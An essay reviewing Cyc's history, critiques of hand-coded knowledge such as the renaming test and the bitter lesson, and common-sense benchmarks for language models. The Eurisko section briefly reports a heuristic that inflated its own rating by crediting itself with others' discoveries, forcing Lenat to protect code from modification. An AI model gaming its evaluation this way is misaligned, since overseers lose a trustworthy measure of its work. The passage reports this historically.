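Lenat and Marcus also note in a footnote that people trust calculators and calendar apps, which have almost none of the 16 capabilities, because they understand what these tools are good for. Someone might trust a language model in the same way on tasks where its error rate is known to be low. The case for full explanations is stronger where a single mistake does serious harm, or where the person affected has a right to dispute the decision.

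In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assessed three kinds of system against Lenat and Marcus's list. They share Lenat and Marcus's goals but are building s(CASP), a logic-programming rival to Cyc.

| System | Fully meets | Partly meets | Does not meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Deep learning, including language models | 4 | 5 | 7 |
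| s(CASP) | 15 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers based these marks on their own judgment, not on tests, and gave the best ones to their own system. They also failed Cyc on quantifiers, although CycL has nested quantifiers, because they took that item to mean coping with missing information. Their failing marks for speed and breadth of knowledge are still telling, because they were sympathetic to Cyc and Lenat had spent much of his career on both problems.

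### Does the parent smile?

Lenat and Marcus illustrate their point by deducing whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling.

The logical version of the situation has three variables: a person *p*, a daughter *d* and an event *e*. It states that *p* sees *e*, that *e* is an event of walking, and that *d* is the one walking. To capture the word "first", it adds that no earlier event exists in which *d* walks. Nothing in this description mentions smiling, so the engine needs some everyday rules to get from the situation to the answer. The rule that people love their children looks like this:

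`(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))`

Here ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies", so the formula means that every person loves each of their children.

The engine starts by assuming that *p* is not smiling during *e*, the opposite of what it must prove. It then combines statements two at a time, matching the variables in one to the terms in another, and adds each result to the statements it can use. It stops when it has derived both a statement and its negation. Lenat and Marcus give the first two steps and say that about half a dozen more follow. The table completes the chain in the most natural way and merges some of the smaller steps.

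| Everyday rule | Combined with | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A daughter is one of a person's children | The rule that people love their children | People love their daughters |
| | The situation | *p* loves *d* |
| Anyone who sees an event knows who did what | The situation | *p* knows that *d* walked |
| A first step is a significant accomplishment | The situation | *d* has accomplished something significant |
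| Learning that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes a person happy | The three conclusions above | *p* is happy |
| People smile when something makes them happy | *p* is happy | *p* is smiling |
| | The assumption that *p* is not smiling | Contradiction |

The situation and the six rules are taken as given, so the assumption must be false, and *p* is smiling. The same chain of reasoning explains why: your daughter is your child, you love your children, and so on.

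Even this small example needs more than six rules. The rule about seeing an event lets the engine infer that *p* knows who walked, but not that *p* knows it was the first time. A parent who wrongly thought the child had been walking for weeks might not react. The six rules also don't specify when the smile happens, although the question asks about the moment of the step. Lenat and Marcus reasonably assume a larger set of background rules, but gaps like these are why Cyc's staff needed decades and tens of millions of assertions.

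Lenat and Marcus put "theorem proving" in quotation marks because the result is an argument rather than a proof. Each step is logically sound, but the rules have exceptions. If each of the six rules held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). If an argument relied on a hundred such independent rules that each held 99% of the time, they would all hold only about 37% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and they understate how often the conclusion is true, since a parent may smile for some other reason even when a rule fails. But they show that a long argument can be unreliable even if every step is sound, and Cycorp advertises arguments hundreds or even thousands of steps long. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge the problem and suggest being suspicious of any deduction that has hardly any parallel in human writing, just as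 one might be suspicious of a language model's claim that no logical argument supports.

When exceptions leave Cyc with conflicting arguments, it uses rules to choose between them. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, and most people in Vitoria speak mainly Basque at home (the paper's premise). Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, which suggests that Fred does too. But the statement about Vitoria is more specific, so Cyc chooses the argument based on it and concludes that Fred speaks mainly Basque at home.

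Deduction also lets a limited number of rules replace a vast number of stored facts. For example, Cyc can deduce that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are different individuals. Storing every such fact about pairs of individuals would take more than 10²⁰ entries, and even rules such as "no moose is a mouse" would number about a hundred million for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Cyc's staff instead linked Cyc to the standard biological classification and added a single rule that two groups are assumed to have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from everything in Cyc would yield tens of billions of new conclusions.

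### An expressive language and 1,100 reasoners

The more a logical language can express, the harder it is to reason in. In first-order logic, which has variables and quantifiers, a thorough search will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows. If it doesn't follow, the search may go on forever. Higher-order logic, which also allows statements about properties and about other statements, lacks even that guarantee. Most builders of symbolic systems therefore choose a simpler language, such as triples or logic without variables, to get answers faster. Lenat and Marcus dismiss these languages as "baby-talk" because the languages can't express much of what people routinely tell each other.

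Cyc stores each assertion in its expressive language, CycL, but does most of its reasoning outside that language. It may also store the same knowledge in other forms that suit particular kinds of question, each with its own specialised reasoner. One reasoner handles relations that chain together, such as being located inside something. To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general engine would have to go from city to state to country and so on up to the galaxy. The specialised reasoner works out all such chains in advance and looks up the answer in one step. Other reasoners solve sets of linear equations, apply the quadratic formula or balance chemical equations.

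Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. It runs the fastest one that can make progress on a problem, then considers the whole set again for what remains. It repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of its allotted time. When an application is still too slow, Cycorp's staff show experts the steps Cyc took and ask how they avoid such laborious reasoning. The experts' answer often becomes a new reasoner.

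If all of these failed, Cyc could in principle fall back on a general theorem prover, which could try any problem. Lenat wrote in a footnote that more than a million queries in a row had reached it as a last resort and timed out, and that this had been happening for decades. About ten years before the paper, the team quietly switched it off. Lenat wrote that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster without this "attractive but useless nuisance".

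This admission is awkward because the paper's main example is a piece of general theorem proving. But the prover only received queries that every faster method had already failed on, and only for a limited time, so the admission does not show that general proving fails on easy problems. A question like the one about the smiling parent would probably never have reached the prover. Cyc could still reason, since its specialised reasoners could pass results to each other in a common language and leave a trail for people to check.

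But it does weaken the argument for expressive logic. Lenat and Marcus insist on a language that can represent anything people say because a system must also draw the conclusions that people would draw. Without the general prover, Cyc can draw only the conclusions that some combination of its special methods can reach. It can therefore represent questions it cannot answer, and the extra expressiveness is of little use for those. Lenat and Marcus call it a trap to assume that one form of knowledge, and so one fast reasoning method, would be enough for everything. They also accuse neural-network researchers of looking for a "free lunch", but the same criticism applies to looking for a single engine that could reason about anything.

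The admission fits one of Lenat's older views well. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum guessed that intelligence needs no undiscovered master mechanism, because strategies for reasoning are just more knowledge. Cyc's 1,100 reasoners look like that idea put into practice. But people had to encode this knowledge by hand, as they had Cyc's facts, often by interviewing experts, which is how the builders of expert systems had worked.

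Tudor and colleagues object that this arrangement uses a lot of computing power, both to run many reasoners and to decide which of them to use. Their alternative, s(CASP), has few mechanisms. It works backwards from the question through the rules that could answer it, and it distinguishes between failing to prove a statement and proving it false. They report that it often answers in under a second in a simulated household, even for some large programs. They also say that builders keep many logic programs small and specialised because large ones run slowly. They have not shown that a few general mechanisms would work on a knowledge base the size of Cyc's, where Lenat's general prover failed.

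### Five ways to join Cyc to a language model

Lenat and Marcus wanted a hybrid system that joins a language model to a symbolic component, rather than a replacement of language models with Cyc. They wrote that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad enough, its English not good enough and its reasoning not fast enough. They described five ways of building a hybrid, and in four of them Cyc supplies something that the language model lacks.

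The simplest is a check on falsehoods, in which each system would argue against the other's claims, for example by having to explain their negations. Google's chatbot Bard already offered to check its answers with a web search but still made things up, which Lenat and Marcus took as a warning that such combinations are hard to get right.

Cyc could also improve models' training data by writing out millions or billions of common-sense statements, including those too obvious for anyone to have written down. If it understood English better, it could also screen existing text for falsehoods, or repair a false statement by adding the context in which it is true. How useful the extra statements would be depends on how much unstated knowledge models have already picked up from ordinary writing. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus thought models had not picked up enough.

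In another proposal, Cyc would work during a conversation, deriving what follows from the last few things said and passing the results back to the language model to put into English. Lenat and Marcus hoped this would multiply what a model could say, since a few facts can have many consequences.

Cyc could also supply explanations, as in a project Lenat and Marcus described between Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital. The project used records that linked patients' genomes to their diseases. Statistical methods found many correlations between mutations and diseases, most of them noise. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could account for each correlation. In one example, a mutation lay next to a gene that coded for a protein, which could speed up a certain reaction. Some ten steps later, the result was interference with the way the body breaks down bone, and early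 osteoporosis. A chain like this usually implied something else that researchers could check, such as slightly raised levels of active vitamin D in the same patients. Explaining a known correlation was also far quicker than having Cyc generate plausible causes unprompted.

Using statistics to find correlations and logic to explain them is an attractive division of labour. But the statistical part was not a language model, and Lenat and Marcus don't report how many correlations Cyc explained or how many of its predictions proved correct.

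The remaining proposal has the language model help Cyc, by translating English into CycL. Somebody asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on 25 September 2022. The output amazed Cycorp's staff for a moment, until they read it closely. The last line was:

`(touched ?object ?date)`

GPT-3's translation treated the date as the thing doing the touching, got several of Cyc's terms wrong, and left out "you". Lenat and Marcus still thought it might be close enough to be useful, since repairing a garbled translation might be easier for Cyc than starting from English alone.

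From this they sketched a self-improving cycle. The model would translate ordinary sentences into rough CycL, and Cyc would clean up each translation and check whether it could already prove or disprove the statement. Cyc would also turn its own assertions into English and have the model translate them back. Since the correct CycL is already known, every mistake would become a training example, and the translations should steadily improve. If this worked, Cyc could learn by reading, an ability Lenat had expected it to have by the mid-1990s.

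Cyc can't check a model's claim, screen a training text or reason about a conversation until a person or a program has translated the English into CycL. If a language model does the translation, the reasoning starts with a step that nobody can audit in the way Lenat and Marcus want. Cyc could then reason correctly from a mistranslated sentence, and the full trace would make the answer look more trustworthy than it is.

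The paper describes what a hybrid system might do but reports no test of one, so it leaves open whether a hybrid would make fewer mistakes than a language model alone. Its evidence is one mistranslated sentence from GPT-3 and a medical project that used no language model. Two years later, Tudor and colleagues still described pairing Cyc with a language model as "purely an idea for the future", though they noted that they and others had already joined language models to s(CASP).

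### After Lenat

Cycorp does not appear to have published a test of any of the five proposals since Lenat's death. The company still sells Cyc, which it calls "Machine Reasoning AI", for work such as hospital operations and supply chains. Its undated product page lists more than 25 million axioms, 1.5 million concepts and 1,100 inference engines. Cycorp advertises human common sense and knowledge, "not patterns and statistics", which presents Cyc more as an alternative to language models than as something to combine with them.

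Marcus has continued to make the argument, but Cyc features in it less and less. Even in his obituary of Lenat, he judged Cyc "neither a success nor a failure" and did not expect anyone to replace language models with it. In a September 2025 essay for *The New York Times*, summarised in Simanaitis Says' *Rethinking A.I. Part 2* (2025), he asked for proper world models, some core knowledge built in from the start, and neurosymbolic systems (hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods) with different tools for different problems. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call the neurosymbolic approach the most promising path to robust reasoning and describe it as a "broad church" with many possible designs.

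Systems that combine language models with explicit reasoning now include products that Lenat might not have recognised as relatives of Cyc. In May 2026, Marcus (2026) called AI companies' growing use of symbolic tools an "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years. He said much the same in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) when OpenAI's new model wrote compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar puzzle environments as it solved them, but added that the key question was how robust this ability was.

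These later claims support a narrower position than the one in the 2023 paper. Lenat and Marcus wanted explicit reasoning steps, but they also wanted explicit premises that people had checked, with their sources recorded. A model that writes its own symbolic notes may provide the steps, but nobody has checked the premises. If Marcus is right about these systems, they are evidence for explicit reasoning but little evidence about whether anyone needs a curated store of common sense.

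Other researchers still want that store. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) describe a workshop of more than 50 researchers that revived Cyc's goal in a different form. They argue that AI still lacks a general source of knowledge that people can inspect and verify, and that this hampers robot planning and fact-checking. The paper's 32 authors include Michael Witbrock, who had published work on Cyc with Lenat, and Gopal Gupta, one of the researchers behind s(CASP).

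They blame part of Cyc's isolation on its licence. Outsiders could use OpenCyc, a free version, but it contained only a small fraction of Cyc. The new resource would therefore be open-source, and a nonprofit foundation would run it. Engineers could install a module of knowledge as easily as any other software package, and each statement would come with its source and the context in which it applies. Contributors would work on getting different logical languages to operate together instead of arguing over the ideal one. That would be a large job, since there is still no easy way to translate knowledge between them.

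In this plan, language models would be among the first users of the resource and would also help build it, by writing out their knowledge in explicit form, interviewing experts and drafting formal statements for people to check. This resembles the translation cycle that Lenat and Marcus proposed, except that people would do the checking instead of Cyc.

The argument that AI needs such a resource is uneven. Chaudhri and colleagues say that people easily beat chatbots at basic arithmetic because people learn the rules, but the study they cite tested ChatGPT in 2023 and is weak evidence about later models. Income tax is a better example, because the rules are written down and an answer has to follow them exactly. Chaudhri and colleagues also concede that other methods have made great progress on many of the jobs Lenat had in mind for Cyc, including translation, information retrieval and speech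 understanding. In 1995 Lenat asked how far people would get with something simpler that lacked everyday common sense, and said that experience would settle the question. The group writes that, thirty years later, it has not been conclusively settled.

Cycorp's experience may be a warning for them. When it tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the chains of command grew longer. The new plan calls for contributors from many fields and institutions, including students, and relies on shared conventions to do what Lenat did with one close-knit group of about 50 people.

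## The third reading: Cyc was wrong about more than data entry

Reviving Cyc's goal with more contributors and an open licence makes sense if the original failed for practical reasons. The harshest critics think Cyc would have failed even with free labour and unlimited time. They argue that its symbols meant nothing to the machine, that it had no general way to learn, and that hand-coded knowledge always loses eventually to methods that use more computing power. These arguments are separate, and the success of language models supports some more than others.

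### The renaming test

Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, reprint the exchange over Yudkowsky's test, in which random symbols replace all the English names in a program. Cyc's statement that dogs are mammals, `(#$genls #$Dog #$Mammal)`, might become:

`(#$G1757 #$G1758 #$G1759)`

Suppose someone makes the same replacements everywhere, in the rules and the inference engine as well as the facts. The engine then works exactly as before. If it could combine this statement with another to conclude that dogs are animals, it can still draw the matching conclusion about G1758. But the conclusion no longer seems to be about dogs to the person reading it. On Yudkowsky's view, the reader had always supplied the connection to dogs.

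Yudkowsky called nearly everything in Cyc fake knowledge. He compared it to training a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" in the right order, when the trainer cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. He added that a chimpanzee's brain is vastly more sophisticated than Cyc.

Hanson answered that computers already did many things no chimpanzee could learn. He thought researchers should look for whichever weak ability was most likely to lead to stronger ones, and that nobody knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was the one to start with. His advice has held up better than his example, because predicting the next word is also a weak ability, and it has led much further than answering questions from a hand-made database.

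Neither version of the renaming test separates Cyc from a language model. If someone renames everything consistently, inside and out, both systems run as before. Engineers could shuffle the numbers that stand for a language model's tokens before training and get an equally good model. If someone scrambles only the words that users type, both systems fail, and so, as Hanson pointed out, would a person. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies equally to language models, which would have no knowledge if arbitrary symbols could never hold any. A critic can accept that conclusion, but it conflicts with Yudkowsky's own standard, which was what a program can do, because language models can do a great deal.

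The commenter who defended Cyc by analogy to code-breaking gave the example "The G1757 is in relation G1758 to the G1759", which could mean that the cat is on the mat or that the dog is under the sofa. Adding a statement about the shape of a G1757's pupils rules out dogs. But "pupil" is itself only a symbol, so other statements have to connect pupils to eyes, and eyes to light. The commenter warned that a symbol that appears only a few times will probably stay ambiguous.

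That warning applies to Cyc. Cycorp's figures of 25 million axioms and 1.5 million concepts give about 17 axioms per concept. Even if each axiom mentions three concepts, the average concept appears only 50 times. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and trains on ten trillion, the average token appears 100 million times. That is about two million times as often, though both averages hide large differences between common and rare items.

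The relations between words can't settle everything a word means. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" in every book ever written, along with "clockwise" and every other word that depends on them. All the relations would stay the same, and no reader could discover the swap without looking at a hand or a clock. Yudkowsky also complained that Cyc could neither sense nor act, and here he had a point. A model that trains on captioned photographs has some link to the physical world. But only a small part of what people mean by common sense depends on such a link, and someone who has never seen a barn can still work out that it can't be inside a horse.

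### A store of facts with no way to learn

Yudkowsky made a better argument elsewhere in Hanson and Yudkowsky. He separated what a mind knows, such as how gravity works, from the algorithms that let it think at all, such as those the brain uses to turn light into objects. People can examine their knowledge but can't observe these algorithms. He thought AI researchers had therefore written down the knowledge and left out the algorithms, which do most of the thinking. He wrote that a small amount of such knowledge does nothing, and that adding a huge amount at huge expense doesn't change this.

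Training gives a neural network some of that missing machinery. Each wrong prediction changes the weights, and the model uses those same weights to read, recall and write. Nobody has to specify how a sentence about kettles should affect a later answer about tea. In Cyc, a new assertion only lengthened the list of statements the engine could search. If the engine then became too slow, people had to write another specialised reasoner.

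On this view, Lenat drew the wrong lesson from AM and Eurisko, and the history in *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) gives that some support. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why AM had done so well at mathematics. AM invented concepts by making small changes to code in the programming language Lisp, which is so close to mathematics that a small change to a useful function often gives another useful function. When Lenat tried the same method on heuristics, the results were nearly always useless, and he had to design a new language for Eurisko. The lesson of this history is about how a program represents its ideas rather than how many facts it has.

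Eurisko also needed a lot of supervision. Lenat let it run overnight and removed the bad heuristics each morning. He gave himself 60% of the credit for its first war-game victory and the program 40%. One heuristic earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Lenat had to put part of the code where Eurisko couldn't change it. A network in pretraining can't inflate its score this way, because the training text determines the correct next word and a separate program calculates the error. Eurisko may have stalled because it lacked common sense, as Lenat believed, but it also lacked a reliable test of whether its changes were improvements.

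Liu concludes that Cyc failed, which is hard to dispute by its original standard of a machine that learns and makes discoveries by itself. Liu found that Cyc had made no autonomous discoveries and had never taken part in the public benchmarks researchers use to compare systems. Most papers about Cyc described ways to enter information, and few described its output. Its known commercial uses were ordinary expert systems, database integration and search, much like the products IBM and Oracle sold, and Liu found no evidence that common sense gave Cyc an advantage over them.

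Cyc's lack of benchmark results is weaker evidence against it than its lack of discoveries. Cycorp kept most of its work private, and Cyc can't be said to have failed tests it never took. But Lenat predicted that Cyc would do its own research, and its four decades without a discovery count against that prediction.

Lenat's defenders can reply that Cyc may have been too small or that its knowledge may have been in the wrong format. Hanson raised both possibilities in 2011. In either case, Cyc's failure would be weak evidence against the claim that machines mainly lack knowledge.

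Nobody can rule out the first reply, that Cyc only needed to be bigger. Yudkowsky was sure that size made no difference, and said he wouldn't fear Cyc with a million programmers and a computer the size of the moon, but no one has run that experiment. Cyc did grow from a million assertions to about 30 million, though, and if size were all it needed, one would expect at least some signs of independent learning along the way.

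More evidence supports the second reply. In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, Copeland (1997) called Cyc the most severe test so far of the idea that a machine can think by manipulating stored statements. He was disappointed by how it handled substances, causes, inconsistent beliefs and the frame problem, which is the difficulty of telling a program everything that an action leaves unchanged. The format was also hard to use. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy, and a trained specialist could spend several minutes working out where a new statement belonged.

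But blaming the format contradicts a view that mattered to Lenat. Hanson's post quotes a 1993 article in which Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that content was the bottleneck, and that researchers could get only so far by adjusting architecture, implementation and representation. They dismissed these three as "AIR", as in empty air. If the wrong representation ruined Cyc, then one of the things they dismissed was decisive. In the same passage they called Cyc an engineering project to build a resource that many programs could share, not simply an experiment to test a hypothesis. That is a reasonable way to run a project, but it makes Cyc's failure difficult to interpret.

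The argument about learning does the most damage to Lenat's extreme hypothesis, that intelligence requires no sophisticated undiscovered mechanism. A stubborn defender could still point out that researchers already knew how to train a neural network by many small corrections when Lenat and Feigenbaum published the hypothesis in 1987. Later designs improved on those networks a great deal, but the 1987 networks most obviously lacked text and computing power.

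### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known argument against projects like Cyc is about computing power. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. His reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers plan as if they will always have the computers they have now, so adding what they know about the problem seems the obvious way to improve a program. But over a slightly longer period than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it do better.

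Sutton gives four cases:

| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's structure | Massive search, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge and special features of the game | Search, together with learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep learning |
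| Computer vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed features | Neural networks that learn their own features |

In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton sees the same sequence recur in AI research. Researchers build in their knowledge, which helps in the short term and feels satisfying. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who took the opposite approach and scaled up search or learning. The lesson is bitter because the winning method is not the one most of the field had hoped for.

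Sutton doesn't mention Cyc, but few projects fit the description better. A typical project ends before computers have changed much, but Cyc lasted long enough for the growth in computing power to matter. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows about 700,000-fold between 1984 and 2023. But Lenat's team once estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes to write and debug, and a faster computer does little to shorten that.

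Lenat and Sutton started from a similar belief that the contents of a mind are endlessly complicated, and that nobody will find a neat theory of space, objects or other people that captures them. Lenat concluded that somebody had to write out the complications, while Sutton thought this was hopeless and that researchers should build only the methods that can find them. He wants machines that can make discoveries as people do, rather than ones "which contain what we have discovered".

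The four cases don't fully support so general a rule. Each field has a fairly clear measure of success, such as winning the game, getting the word right or labeling the picture correctly, but common sense doesn't. The winning systems also still contain human design, though people built in less than before and what they built in was more general. Sutton notes that vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. This builds in the human knowledge that a cat looks much the same in the left corner of a picture as in the right.

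### Throwing away human knowledge

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, is an even purer case. It used a single neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, while its predecessor had a separate network for each task. It reached superhuman strength after three days of training.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky treated the success of a program that had discarded all human Go theory as evidence against Hanson. He understood Hanson to be saying that accumulated human knowledge would keep any one AI system from improving rapidly in many fields at once. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but he argued that people also had everything they needed to master Go and still took centuries to learn what the machine learned in three days. If Hanson now wanted to argue that the wider world contains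 facts no fast learner could pick up quickly, Yudkowsky said, he should state that as a new assumption so that everyone could watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that he had never expected simple tools to fail at narrow tasks. Computers sort lists far better than people can, and linear regression, which fits a line to data, makes superhuman predictions from a few lines of mathematics. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool, but saw no reason to think it was the last one anybody would need. Most software that does a broad job combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and he thought a general AI would do the same. The best evidence on this would come from broad systems.

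Hanson's reply is fair, but it makes his position hard to test, because he can count every success on a single task as one more tool. The weakness in Yudkowsky's case is that most of everyday life has no rulebook like Go's. A program can't play out a daughter's first step a million times to learn whether parents smile unless somebody first writes a simulation of parents, and that would require the knowledge the program is supposed to learn.

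Language models are the broad systems that Hanson was waiting for, and no method has yet produced a comparably general one without human text.

### Sutton on language models

Many people in AI cite Sutton's essay as a reason to build bigger language models. Sutton himself was much less sure when the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in 2025. In the interview, *Richard Sutton*, he agrees that language models use massive computation and keep improving with more of it, up to the limits of the internet. But he says they also improve as developers put more human knowledge into them, "so it feels good", which is the second step in his sequence. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

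He has a more basic objection than the supply of text, which is that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. He says it has no goal in the world, so nothing makes one answer better than another, and it doesn't learn from unexpected events during a conversation. He would rather begin with animals, which learn without schooling, and he thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

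If Sutton is right, language models share part of Cyc's weakness. Both get their knowledge from people, and neither tests it by acting and seeing what follows. Lenat knew about this limit, so his plan ended with a machine doing its own research. He thought the machine could reach that point by absorbing what people already knew. Sutton grants that this could work in principle, but says in practice researchers become attached to the human knowledge and lose to those who never relied on it.

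Patel replied to Sutton that human text may be the best place to start, because a model that already gets some answers right can then learn from being rewarded for them. He added that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they evidently had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computing but has to learn the consequences of actions from the world. That difference is real, but in drawing it Sutton narrows his original complaint, since he allows that a language model can acquire a goal when someone can check the result.

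Patel also gave an example that Lenat could have used, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of how people learn to hunt seals in the Arctic. The hunter has to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. No individual could reason all this out, so the young copy their elders and perhaps improve a step or two. Sutton accepted the account but called such imitation a small layer on top of trial and error. Even if the layer is small, it accounts for most of what people can do that squirrels can't.

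*The Bitter Lesson’s Bitter Lesson*, from the privacy-technology group OpenMined, tries to estimate how much computation a machine would need without that layer. It argues that human text contains the results of evolution and culture in compressed form, and that a machine that didn't use it would have to repeat the work. That might take more than 10⁵⁰ operations, against about 10²⁶ for a current model. The first figure shouldn't be given much weight, because it counts the neural activity of every organism in our ancestry, and nobody proposes to rerun evolution. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered what people had learned from centuries of Go without having to repeat all that play. But text is clearly a very efficient source of knowledge, and Rogers's point that only people can supply it doesn't make it less efficient.

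Sutton has since developed his alternative with David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and they call it the "era of experience". In the talk recorded in Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), Sutton presents it as a shift from human data to machines that learn from their own interactions. Such a machine could presumably discover that kettles boil and that dropped cups break. It would have more trouble understanding Wellington's sadness at Napoleon's death, because a machine can learn what people want and believe only by dealing with them or by reading what they have written.

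## Have language models acquired common sense?

Lenat doubted that a machine could learn what people want and believe by reading about them, because writers leave out what every reader already knows. All three readings of Cyc's history depend on whether he was right. If language models did not get common sense from text, the first reading fails, and the case against hand-encoding loses its best evidence.

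### What text gets wrong about the world

Writers leave out ordinary things and write disproportionately about unusual ones. In 2013 the computer scientists Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme named this second problem reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared roughly 2.8 million times and "exhaled" about 170,000 times. A program that used word frequency to estimate how often events happen would estimate about 17 murders for every breath.

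Pretraining does nothing directly to correct this, because people do write more about murder than about breathing out. But a network also learns from indirect traces, such as the vet's remark about a breathless cat, so its picture of ordinary life could in principle be better or worse than raw word counts would suggest. In 2020 Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi tested the language models of the day, which were tiny by current standards, and found both. The models estimated the likelihood of everyday, unmentioned events better than word counts did, but they also overestimated the likelihood of very rare events, sometimes by more than word counts did.

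### Pronoun puzzles

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test of common sense that he hoped no program could pass by matching words. He based it on a sentence about demonstrators and violence that Terry Winograd used in the early 1970s and Lenat later borrowed. In a typical Winograd schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. Readers know that "it" is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. A program that ignores the changed word will give the same answer both times, so it must get one wrong.

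Programs did poorly on the test for a few years. At a competition in 2016, the best program got 58% of the puzzles right, not far above guessing. By 2019, a language model with extra training on tens of thousands of similar puzzles solved about 90% of Levesque's original set, close to what people manage.

Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped Levesque develop the test, later joined Gary Marcus and others in a paper on its defeat. They did not think the winning programs had the kind of common sense the test was meant to detect. Some of the puzzles were easier than they looked. An earlier analysis had found that simple associations between words pointed to the answer in about one in seven. The extra training also gave the model a lot of practice at one narrow kind of question, and the original puzzles had been online for years.

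Other tests of everyday knowledge gave similar results. Krause and Stolzenburg (2024), in *From Data to Commonsense Reasoning*, took 30 random questions from each of eleven such tests. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, got 73% right, and Meta's Llama 3 got 90%. Some of GPT-3.5's failures were defensible. One question described a family searching the neighbourhood and asked whether their dog had run away or their jewellery had gone missing from the house. GPT-3.5 replied that it couldn't tell. It declined to choose on a third of that test's questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer.

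SimpleBench lasted longer. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. Its makers introduced it as a test on which people with a high-school education beat every leading model. The site's text compares an average of 83.7% for people with 81.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable, but the team has now crossed out the claim that people do better. The human average is a shaky baseline because it comes from only nine people, but it has still become hard to write a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge on which ordinary people clearly beat the best models.

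### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Unlike these tests, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measures whether a model gets an easy question right every time. The researchers collected AI models' blunders that people had shared on social media, sorted them by the skill involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and absurd for a leading model to miss. For one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

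The finished exam has 544 prompts in families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly, and with four tries they could solve every family. When they had to answer correctly on every repeat and every variant, their average score fell to 85.8%.

One model can earn both scores because small error rates compound. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model gets credit for a family only if all 16 of its answers are right, four on each of four prompts. If a model were right 97% of the time on every prompt and its errors were independent, it would get a whole family right about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The five leaders did far better than that, so their errors must cluster. The table shows three imaginary models with the same score on a single try.

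| Where the errors fall | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over every family | 97% | 61% |
| In 15% of families, where the model is right 80% of the time | 97% | 85% |
| In 3% of families, where the model is always wrong | 97% | 97% |

The middle row comes closest to the real results. The leading models seem almost perfect on most of these families and inconsistent on a minority of them. The bottom row can't describe these models because they could solve every family at least some of the time.

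Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that inconsistency matters more when a model works through a long task by itself. If a model is right 97% of the time at each step and a single mistake ruins the job, its chance of success drops below half at the 23rd step. Errors compound in the same way when Cyc builds long arguments from rules that are only usually true.

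People make mistakes on these questions too, so the models' 86% should not be measured against a human score of 100%. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the leading models. The raters did not have to answer 16 times, so this result doesn't show that people are less reliable than the models.

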